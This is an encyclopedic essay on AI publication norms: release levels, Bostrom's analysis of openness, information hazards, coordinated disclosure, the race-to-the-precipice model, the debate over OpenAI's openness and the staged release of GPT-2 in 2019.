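# Openness, Publication Norms and the Offense-Defense Balance of AI Research

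## How AI research is shared, and why some of it is held back

Openness in AI research means making papers, code, training data and trained models public, and sometimes also a laboratory's plans, goals and safety methods. Through the 2010s most AI researchers treated openness as the ordinary way to do science. Since 2019 a number of developers have withheld some of their work for fear that it would help people do harm, and they have argued with their colleagues over when such caution makes sense. Two papers from the University of Oxford address this question directly. Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper analyzes openness in AI development, and a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offers a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders. The debate draws heavily on older ones about software flaws, weapons, and whether true information can be dangerous.

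### What there is to share

A trained AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a long list of numbers called weights. The developer feeds the program a large amount of data, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the program predicts that data well.

A developer can separately release a paper, code, training data or model weights, or offer access through an interface. Readers of a paper learn how the method works and, with enough skill and money, can try to build something like it. Code saves them much of that labor, though training may still take weeks of computing. Training data lets outsiders look for private details, errors and bias, and is necessary to reproduce the model exactly. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines without training it first, copy it, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Access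 through an interface gives users the least, because they can only send requests and receive outputs, while the developer can monitor use, refuse requests or close the account.

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the options for releasing generative AI systems on a six-level scale. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models, based the scale on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022.

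| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See an announcement or hand-picked samples, if anything | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use smaller or more limited versions first, with more to follow | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Enter a request on the developer's site and see the output | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Connect their own software to the model; sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
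| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the weights themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and also inspect and reuse the data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

The further down the table a release falls, the more easily outsiders can audit and improve the system, and the less control the developer has over what they do with it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many outputs a user gets, log suspicious requests and filter the answers. Once people have the weights, they can remove the filter, and the company cannot take the weights back. Hardware still limits who can run them, since ordinary home computers cannot handle the largest models.

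Staged release differs from the other rows on this scale, which describe what people can do with a system on a given day. It is a schedule for moving a system from one row to another, with time between the steps to look for harm. Solaiman places each system by its original form of release, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. A developer can also lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

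Developers can also choose who gets access to a model, which Solaiman calls gating. This works tolerably for hosted systems, where the developer can revoke access, but less well for downloads, because an approved researcher can share the file with others. She still thinks gating is worthwhile because it makes access harder. Interfaces can also leak information about a model. For example, people used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Still, an interface lets outsiders do some research while the developer keeps the weights and a record of use, an arrangement known as structured access.

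According to Solaiman's timeline, developers closed or limited access to language models more often after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. Models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly released more openly, and larger ones, especially from big companies, were mostly more closed. This could be because stronger models may need more care before release, as she suggests, or because companies were protecting valuable products. She lists competition and intellectual property, as well as misuse, as reasons for withholding the code and settings that would help others rebuild a model. She also argues that closing models leaves a few rich companies to decide how the technology behaves and who may examine it.

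### The open norm and what researchers got from it

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and to whom. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane described the norm these developers were departing from. He interviewed 37 people between 2019 and 2021, mostly AI researchers at universities and companies. The sample was not random, and he suspected that those who answered his emails cared more about risk or publication than most of their colleagues.

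AI researchers shared their work mainly through conference papers. They wrote up an experiment in about eight pages and submitted it to one of a few prestigious conferences, such as NeurIPS or ICML, where reviewers judged its scientific merit. They often also posted the paper on a public preprint site, which the conferences tolerated. Many included a link to their code, which reviewers liked to see. When a model cost too much for others to retrain, colleagues generally expected the researchers to release its weights too. Colleagues also expected them to release new datasets, though large companies made exceptions. Google, for example, kept JFT-300M, a collection of labeled images, for its own staff.

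An author who published this way gave up nearly all control over the work. Anyone could use the idea, and the author could ask only for a citation. Patents remained possible, but few researchers sought them. In return, papers won researchers jobs and promotions, and gave employers a quick way to judge who knew what. Submission deadlines organized the working year. Strangers on different continents could build on one another's results without coordinating. Shevlane borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's picture of scientists putting together one jigsaw puzzle. Published code and weights also let readers check that a model performed as its makers claimed.

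Companies published AI research openly on a large scale. Google's AI researchers had 178 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group. Shevlane isn't sure why companies paid for research and then gave it away. His guesses include prestige and the usefulness of having experts on staff. He also wonders whether companies were behaving like universities only until AI made more money. That possibility makes it harder to accept a company's later claim that it is keeping something secret for safety.

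Nobody in this system was responsible for checking whether a paper might harm people outside the field. This would matter less in many sciences. A zoologist who publishes photographs of a new beetle shares only information about it, whereas an AI researcher who uploads a model releases a working system that anyone can repurpose. Shevlane writes that such models have "a kind of 'diplomatic immunity'", because colleagues judge them as scientific findings.

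### Information that can do harm

Scientists in other fields faced this problem earlier. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible and urged his colleagues not to publish research on it. In 2011 an American government advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Some scientists argued that the papers would help researchers recognize dangerous mutations in the wild.

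Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the general problem its name. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it. He leaves false information out. His long catalog begins with the forms that dangerous information can take, and three of them bear on AI research:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
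- An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a capable person can fill out for himself, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Merely showing that a thing is possible can be enough to set others to work on it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Someone who wants to do damage has countless options and must search among them, and a warning that singles out the worst one shortens his search.

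In AI, a file of weights looks most like a data hazard and the method in a paper like an idea hazard. The fit is loose, since weights are closer to a tool than to a true statement. The attention hazard makes it awkward to withhold a model and explain why, because the explanation reveals what the model would be good for. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

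Bostrom, who catalogs the harms that information can cause, thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information may be so beneficial that societies invest too little in it even after counting the harm. Ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt insiders who say that publication would be dangerous. Bostrom says he does not try to measure how common or serious each kind of harm is, so his catalog can help a developer notice a risk but not decide whether to publish.

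### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers routinely face a similar choice between publishing and holding back, and they have a working procedure for it. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that small shops use to run their websites, which lets anyone get a shop's whole customer list by typing a certain string into the search box. If she announces the flaw at once, shop owners and thieves will both learn of it before there is a fix. If she says nothing, the next person to find it may be a thief, and the shops will have no warning.

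So she writes privately to the company that makes the program, and they agree on a date when she will publish what she found. The company's programmers write a patch, a small change that removes the weakness. The program now treats anything entered in the search box as plain text and never as a command. Shops install the patch. On the agreed date she publishes her findings, so that shops that have not updated learn why they should, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. This is called coordinated disclosure, though many people call it responsible disclosure.

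A company that expects a flaw in its product to eventually be made public has a reason to fix it quickly. Shevlane reports that many security experts defended open publication on these grounds. Officials have sometimes preferred secrecy. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. The department's research agency, DARPA, then funded a new center to coordinate defense against such programs.

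The procedure depends on someone being responsible for the faulty program and able to fix it, and on users being able to install the fix before most attackers learn to exploit the flaw. If any of these conditions fails, delay helps much less.

### Offense and defense

A published flaw helps both attackers and defenders, and the sensible question is which it helps more. This comparison is usually called the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the problem that much of what one state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off rivals' colonies. Two states that both want peace can therefore frighten each other into arming.

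Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides the question of advantage into one about money and one about timing.

One question is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar of an opponent's attacking power. If the figure were a hypothetical 50 cents and one state added $100 million of arms, its neighbor could restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state would respond with $25 million, and the additions would keep shrinking, totaling about $200 million. If the figure were $1.50, the responses would grow to $150 million, then $225 million, with no natural end. Another question is whether striking first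 with existing forces gives a state an advantage. If it does, a state that merely fears an attack has a reason to launch one.

Before 1914, European leaders misjudged the offense-defense balance. Bismarck's wars had been quick and easy for the winner, and statesmen assumed that the next one would be too. They committed themselves to allies in advance, spent heavily on arms, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. Then trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. People act on what they believe the balance to be, and they may find out only afterward whether they were right.

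Writers on AI publication use "offense-defense balance" to describe whether publishing a finding helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. This differs slightly from Jervis's meaning, which concerned states that could each attack and defend, and that chose which to spend money on. A publication gives everyone the same text at once, and the attackers and defenders who read it are usually different people, with different skills and different amounts of time.

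### The two Oxford groups

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on big questions, including the risk of human extinction and the effects of advanced AI. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough counts it among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. It closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The statement does not include the faculty's reasons.

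Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, inside the institute in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI. It succeeded two smaller research groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. It left the university in 2021, when Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI told its supporters at the time that the university would not let him hold both positions. The center became an independent non-profit, so it continued its work after the institute closed three years later. Its annual report for 2025 described a new office in London and plans for a larger presence in Washington.

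## Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness in AI development

In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Donors had committed $1 billion, though the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny part of this in the first few years.

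Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that he thought the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have powers that everyone else lacked. Levy asked whether this would also help Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI vastly stronger than all the others, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

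In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom quotes Musk's argument and asks whether it is sound. He released the paper as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and calls his conclusions tentative. He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing ideas freely and promptly, but stresses that it comes in many kinds and degrees. Even the most open laboratory of the time could have been more open, for instance by letting outsiders listen in on its meetings through live webcams.

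### What sharing does in the near term

Other people can use an existing program or algorithm at almost no cost and without taking it away from its author, so releasing it lets more people benefit. Bostrom expected the gain to be small because AI researchers already published so much of their work.

In the longer term, openness also affects investment in research. A company that has to give away all its ideas may not recover what it spent on finding them. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that temporary monopolies raise prices now, but their profits fund later inventions. Companies would still have some reasons to invest without those profits. A company that does its own research has staff who can understand other people's, and an inventor gets a head start because copying takes time. A mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits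 even if its rivals copy the technique. Young researchers want to show what they can do, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better ones. Openness also cuts the cost of patent disputes and keeps laboratories from repeating one another's work.

The effect of openness therefore depends on whether one laboratory chooses to share or a rule makes everybody share. Under a general rule, every developer would expect to earn less from its ideas, so total spending on research might fall, and Bostrom can't say whether progress would then speed up or slow down. A single laboratory that opens its work for altruistic reasons leaves other companies free to profit from secrecy, so others benefit from its work with less risk to research spending. Even then, in a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free innovation sometimes displaces so much commercial research that growth slows. Bostrom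 still thinks a philanthropic funder would probably speed progress more by sharing, at least for theory and general methods that don't compete directly with a company's product.

Bostrom also thinks faster progress would be good in the near term. Road accidents killed about 1.2 million people a year at the time, and better automated driving might one day prevent most of those deaths. He weighs such benefits against autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. A laboratory can't easily share only the helpful research, because basic methods work across many applications. Bostrom treats most of these dangers as familiar problems of new technology, which the benefits of past economic growth have far outweighed. This is a reasonable guess for ordinary software, but it relies heavily on past experience, and the rest of his paper is about a technology that might not follow the same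 pattern.

### Faster progress

In his long-term analysis, Bostrom asks how openness would affect two problems raised by AI systems at least as capable as people at nearly everything. The control problem is how to design such systems to do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have them to use them for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, making the race to build advanced AI closer, or drawing more outsiders into the work.

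The speed of AI development matters more to people alive now than to future generations. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly reduce the death rate, even a modest delay would mean many more deaths. Earlier AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but it would leave less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom suspects that safety researchers already share most of their work, so a general move toward openness would help them less than it would help people trying to make AI more powerful. He adds in a note that the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, which is a reason to give it time to catch up.

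Bostrom gives all of this little weight because he thinks one laboratory's decision to share somewhat more would have at most a modest effect on when advanced AI arrives.

### A closer race

Bostrom's main worry is that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms or even the same code, a developer can get ahead only through advantages in computing power or data. More groups could then work near the frontier, and the leader would have less time to spare.

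A laboratory with a small lead can't pause for safety work without losing that lead. Suppose it finishes an advanced AI and needs six more months to design, build and test ways to control it. Some of that work may be impossible to do earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. If a rival is six weeks behind and less careful, it may launch first. With enough rivals, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards. The laboratories could all agree to wait, but agreement gets harder as their number grows. Real pauses at AI companies have since begun to test this claim about incentives.

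A close race also discourages developers from running a safe but weaker system. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, a leader with a long head start can accept the slower speed for a while and use that time to improve the safe version or persuade others not to launch the dangerous one. A leader with a close rival would lose first place by doing so.

### The race model

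Bostrom had already worked out the incentives in a simple mathematical model. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

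A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, since it has to make up the whole gap in capability by skimping. It would then expect slightly less than s − D. So the follower has no reason to overtake as long as

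(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest level of safety it can without being overtaken. The paper gives this level as D/e, or 1 if D is at least as large as e.

A lead must be at least 1 to cover the whole delay that complete safety requires. If that delay is six months, a lead of 0.1 is about 18 days and a lead of 0.5 is three months.

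| Leader's lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity barely helps when the lead is small, but it removes the danger altogether when the lead is large, because the follower would then rather let a safe leader win than win recklessly itself.

A leader's safety of D/e, its lead divided by enmity, is the best case. When enmity is below 1, the follower is no worse off taking fewer precautions than it needs to, so long as it still loses the race, and the leader must then cut its own safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a follower that takes no precautions leaves the leader with a safety of 0.1. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

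To calculate an average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 1, full enmity and public capabilities, two teams produce a disaster in two races out of three, and five teams in five out of six. More teams usually make things worse, since the best two are likely to be closer in capability.

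They also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase risk, which they call the curse of too much information. With μ = 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, the average risk is about 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's capability, and zero when no team knows even its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety, while a team that knows no capabilities has to choose based on the average gap, which is wide enough here to make full safety worthwhile. Bostrom cites this result as a reason to hesitate about publishing capabilities.

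The model has no variable for openness. Bostrom connects the model to policy by reasoning that shared code shrinks D and adds teams, which seems right but leaves out any effect openness might have on enmity. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do, as real teams can try to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same model as one in which each firm watches and responds to the other's progress. Publishing capabilities can therefore increase the danger when teams choose only once and reduce it when they can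 respond to one another. I would trust the second model more for companies that compete over several years, though neither is close to a forecast.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a short artificial race led to unsafe choices, which fits the follower's temptation in the model. However, the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell on the individual player, whereas a disaster in the race model harms everyone.

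### Who would hold the power

Bostrom agrees with Musk that a closer race should make it less likely that one small group keeps the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He is less sure who would gain influence instead, because that depends on what is scarce.

If computing power is the bottleneck, openness favors those who are already rich and powerful, since they can buy or control the machines. If the bottleneck is one last clever idea, openness favors small groups, because they can add that idea to what everyone else has published instead of having to discover everything themselves.

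Bostrom illustrates this in a note with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher has any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, the probability that a lone researcher has had a given idea is p = 1 − exp(−ry), and the probability that they have had all k is p^k. For a group of n researchers who pool their ideas, these probabilities are q = 1 − exp(−rny) and q^k.

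Suppose r is 0.01, so that a researcher would need a century on average to find a particular idea, and everyone has ten years. A lone researcher has a 9.5 percent chance of finding a given idea, and a group of 100 has a 99.995 percent chance. If only one idea is missing, the group is about 10.5 times as likely to succeed. If five are missing, the lone researcher's chance drops to about 1 in 128,000 while the group's stays above 99.9 percent, so the group is about 128,000 times as likely to succeed. Openness is like the case with one missing idea, while secrecy is like the case with five because each group has to find everything itself.

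Bostrom says that in the open case a group's chance of winning might be roughly proportional to its size, which would suggest a ratio of 100 rather than 10.5. The ratio is lower here because the group is almost certain to succeed within ten years, and its chance can't exceed 100%. Over about five weeks, when both chances are small, the ratio is about 95. The group finds the last idea before the lone researcher 100 times out of 101.

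Spreading power also has dangers. Bostrom calls a world in which a single body, such as a world government, can settle the biggest disputes a singleton, and openness makes one less likely. If mature biotechnology let people cheaply engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, and protection against it were ruinously expensive, somebody would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. The more independent groups could make it, the sooner that would happen. A world of many equal powers might also fail to stop companies from creating enormous numbers of digital workers and running them in miserable conditions.

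Bostrom doubts Altman's hope that many AIs would hold one another in check. AIs that share a design may share its flaws, and openness makes shared designs more likely because laboratories can all build on the same code. Competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people either, just as competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Bostrom can imagine AIs with different goals competing for human customers as companies do, but this would require a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

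### Wider engagement

Openness also lets outsiders help with AI research. An equal boost to safety work and to work on making AI stronger would only speed everything up, so Bostrom looks for reasons why safety would gain more. One is that people are more easily overoptimistic about safety than about performance, because a team soon finds out if its AI is weak but may not find out that it is dangerous until too late. Outsiders have less stake in the project and can correct that optimism. They may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and no single company can capture the value.

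The argument could go the other way for an unusually conscientious laboratory, where outsiders would dilute the focus on safety. Bostrom warns in a note that most groups will consider themselves unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

Knowing what AI can do and what developers plan to do with it would help governments and other organizations prepare. This knowledge could also make it easier for a government to take over a leading project. Publishing code would make a takeover harder, because the government would have less to seize. Developers can share their capabilities and plans without publishing code, which is why Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

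### A verdict for each kind of openness

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous close to advanced AI | Spreads useful tools, but later tightens the race |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else | Brings in outside help on the control problem |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
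| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Helps projects with widely shared goals and builds trust |

He treats data much like code, with the added complication of privacy.

Whether a laboratory should publish its science and code depends on whose interests count, so two people who agree on every prediction in the paper can still disagree about the answer. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has strong reasons to favor sharing, because faster progress gives those people a better chance of living to see the benefits and a closer race gives them a better chance of getting a share. Bostrom points out that getting some of an enormous fortune matters far more to any one person than getting a large part of it. Someone who counts future people equally will care much more about avoiding extinction, which would prevent all the lives that might have followed. On that view, the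 leading developer's ability to stop and fix its system matters a great deal, and a delay of a few years hardly matters.

If advanced AI is decades away, code released today will have spread by then anyway, so sharing it does little to make the final race closer. A laboratory could take the benefits of openness now and close up later. But openness was also supposed to reassure rivals that they would share in the rewards even if they lost, and a rival that knows the laboratory can close at any moment has no such assurance and no less reason to hurry. Opening up later may also be easier than closing, which Bostrom counts as a possible reason to start out closed.

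OpenAI's leaders had similar views. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the company's first research director, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI got closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right policy for the moment because it helped with recruitment. This is nearly the reversible policy in Bostrom's paper, and it is weak as a promise for the same reason.

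Developers could make firmer commitments without publishing any code. Bostrom suggests that they own shares in one another's companies, do joint research and pledge to cooperate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one such pledge to the race model. Every firm promises to give part of any enormous profit to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if all of them sign. If the firms pledge half, to causes they value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half. A leader with a lead of 0.1 over a fully hostile rival would then double its safety from 0.1 to 0.2. The firms often gain from signing, particularly when the race is most dangerous. But they have to believe the winner will pay, and a company that has just built transformative AI may be able to ignore a court.

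### The argument over OpenAI

Critics had attacked OpenAI's plan before Bostrom's paper came out. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Good's one advantage is that he might attract the best researchers. If he publishes what they find, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the most careless person with the resources sets the pace for everyone.

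Alexander concedes that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. People would then have time to adjust many roughly equal systems, and the main question would be who owned them. His case against openness depends on AI leaping from weak to superhuman too quickly for anyone to react, and on control being hard. He also doubts that monopoly is so terrible, since governments have restrained large companies before. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a similar essay, adds that OpenAI made the race closer simply by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind. It says its argument applies even if both laboratories care about safety, because others can use what they publish.

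People who fear concentrated power can reasonably reply that a long lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. The race model guarantees this by assuming that the leader knows exactly how risky its system is and wants to avoid disaster. A secretive laboratory with no close rivals could still misjudge the risk, and outsiders would have no way to tell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the danger. So keeping code secret does not end the race, and may hide it from the public.

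Their fear also corresponds to high enmity in the race model. Someone who thinks that rule by one company would be as bad as a disaster has e = 1. If openness convinces rivals that they will share in the results, it lowers e while shrinking the lead D, and safety depends on the ratio D/e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4. If openness halves the lead and lowers enmity to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5, but if enmity falls only to 0.8, safety drops to 0.25. Bostrom describes both effects in words but doesn't compare them this way. Nobody has measured either effect, and lowering enmity requires a commitment that rivals believe, which reversible openness doesn't provide.

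Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander directly. He wanted overwhelming public support for transparency, including open source AI, and public opposition to secret, large-scale projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need enough computing to affect who could build it. If few organizations own enough machines, publishing the method helps fewer Dr. Amorals than Alexander feared, but it also does less to spread power. Lawrence, in *OpenAI won’t benefit humanity without data-sharing*, raised a similar doubt about data and called open algorithms only a first step. Both objections are consistent with Bostrom's observation that sharing ideas does not change the inequality in computing and data.

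In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna looks for a middle course between complete secrecy and complete openness, both of which she considers very bad. She regards the fear of concentrated power as justified. Like Bostrom, she separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She considers papers and data more useful to other researchers than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description. In her view, publishing all the code for a human-level AI before anyone had tested it would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down.

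She suggests releasing the code that specifies the AI's objective and withholding the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goals reflect society's values. This works best if the goals are written in code that people can read. Much of a modern model's behavior comes from its weights, so an outsider can learn much less about what the model will do by reading its training objective.

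Krakovna also wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines about what to share in the short and long term. She admitted it would be hard to check how much a company was sharing, or to enforce either openness or secrecy, but saw little harm in writing the expectations down.

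## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only its smallest version. Just over three years earlier, OpenAI had promised to encourage open publication. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. It can write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In one published sample, GPT-2 was given opening lines about a herd of unicorns in the Andes that spoke perfect English. It continued in the style of a news report, with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz at the scene.

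OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others by email, or flood social media with abuse. Over the next nine months it released these versions one by one, while its staff and a few partners looked for signs of harm.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

OpenAI was worried that people would deliberately do harm with an AI that worked as designed, whereas the control problem in Bostrom's paper concerns an AI that does something its makers never intended. Shevlane traced the phrase "malicious use of AI" back to 2016, when the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote in an online answer that malicious use was the most important issue in AI safety.

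Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) developed the idea at length. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and the Future of Humanity Institute credited it to researchers from 14 institutions. Seven authors, including Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, worked at the institute, and Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. The report considered attacks that AI might make possible within about five years, such as automated hacking, drones turned into weapons and targeted propaganda. It set aside Bostrom's main worry, a race in which developers neglect safety, as important but outside its subject.

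*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, and left the question open. Holding findings back would be hard even where it seemed wise, because other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with source code. The report recommended studying several arrangements, including risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas, licensing access through a central provider, and sharing research in ways that favor safety. It also recommended that AI researchers learn from computer security, where people report flaws privately first.

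OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by Clark, Page and Amodei, highlighted two options: assessing some research before publication, and sharing some of it only with a small set of trusted organizations. OpenAI later tried versions of both with GPT-2. Soon after the report, it also adopted a charter in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing this publicly at the time.

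### How OpenAI reached its decision

A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that staff spent much of 2018 playing with GPT-2 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, taking care not to show only the best ones, and they became much more worried.

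Cameron gave two other reasons for withholding the model. The decision was partly symbolic, because he and his colleagues expected much stronger models within a few years and thought the field would be unprepared unless it started changing its habits now. The other reason was competition with Google, whose researchers had described a related method in January 2019 and listed realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron concluded that Google would publish in the usual way, and that OpenAI should speak first if it wanted to set the terms of the discussion. Bostrom had worried that a close rival would make a careful laboratory hurry, but in this case the rival gave OpenAI a reason to announce its caution early.

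There is fairly good evidence that the 2018 report influenced this decision. One of its authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap", and that acting on publication norms was harder than saying that people should work them out. The GPT-2 announcement quoted the Charter's line on publishing and presented the decision as a possible early example of it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, including Clark, later wrote OpenAI's own account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI by then. They thanked Haydn Belfield and Rebecca Crootof, who had also co-written the 2018 report, for comments. Cameron and his colleagues gave Shevlane their reasons afterward, when they had an interest in making the decision look principled, but the Charter and OpenAI's post on malicious use both date from the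 year before the decision.

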